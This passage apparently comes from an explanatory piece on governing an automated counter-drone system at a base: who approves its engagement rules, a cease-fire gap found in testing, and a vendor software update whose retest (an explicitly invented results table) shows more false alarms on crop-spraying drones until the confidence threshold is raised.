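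| After a software update: manual mode only, until testers rerun the standard cases and a lawyer decides in writing whether the system needs a new review | The service's programme office | Testers and the service's weapons-review lawyers | The service official who approved the system | The supplier exempts "minor" updates and decides which ones are minor |

The base commander approves six of the rules because they depend on local conditions. Someone more senior should approve the seventh, because every base receives the same update and a base commander who wants the system back in service quickly has a reason to shorten the check.

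The sources don't all support this division. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on the guidance of December 2025, says the department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders discretion, which favours drafting at the base. The inspector general wanted one consolidated policy on roles, authorities and applications. That favours central drafting, though the policy needn't dictate where each base draws its line. On the seventh rule, the two Army officers might let a lawyer at the base give the first opinion, but Buchan's doubts about technical knowledge count against that. None of these sources says who should choose a confidence threshold, so that row rests on the argument that choosing which mistakes to risk is a commander's job.

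Testing reveals a gap in the draft almost at once. A drone crosses the line, the system launches an interceptor, and the drone turns round and leaves. The area rule seems to forbid hitting the drone outside the line, but the cease-fire rule doesn't require the interceptor to stop. The two testers disagree about whether it should break off or finish the attack. The operators add the target leaving the area as a fourth reason to cease fire.

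Six months later the supplier sends an update that helps the software recognise drones carrying bottles of explosives. All seven rules stay the same. The testers rerun 400 recorded flights, half of them by hostile drones and half by drones like the farmer's:

| | Hostile drones flagged, out of 200 | Spraying drones flagged, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Old software, threshold 0.90 | 180 | 2 |
| New software, threshold 0.90 | 194 | 16 |
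| New software, threshold 0.96 | 186 | 3 |

(The results are invented.)

The software evidently confuses tanks of weedkiller with bottles of explosives. The written threshold is still 0.90, but a score of 0.90 no longer means what it did when the commander approved that threshold. At 0.96, the new software catches more hostile drones than the old version did, but it makes one more mistake about a farmer.

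The memorandum forbids another safety review unless a material change has created a new risk. The testers had to rerun the flights to learn whether this change had, and therefore whether the memorandum allows a new review. With recorded flights, the rerun might take a few hours. The commander can then approve 0.96, and the operations officer can call the farmer for his spraying times and add them to the day's list.
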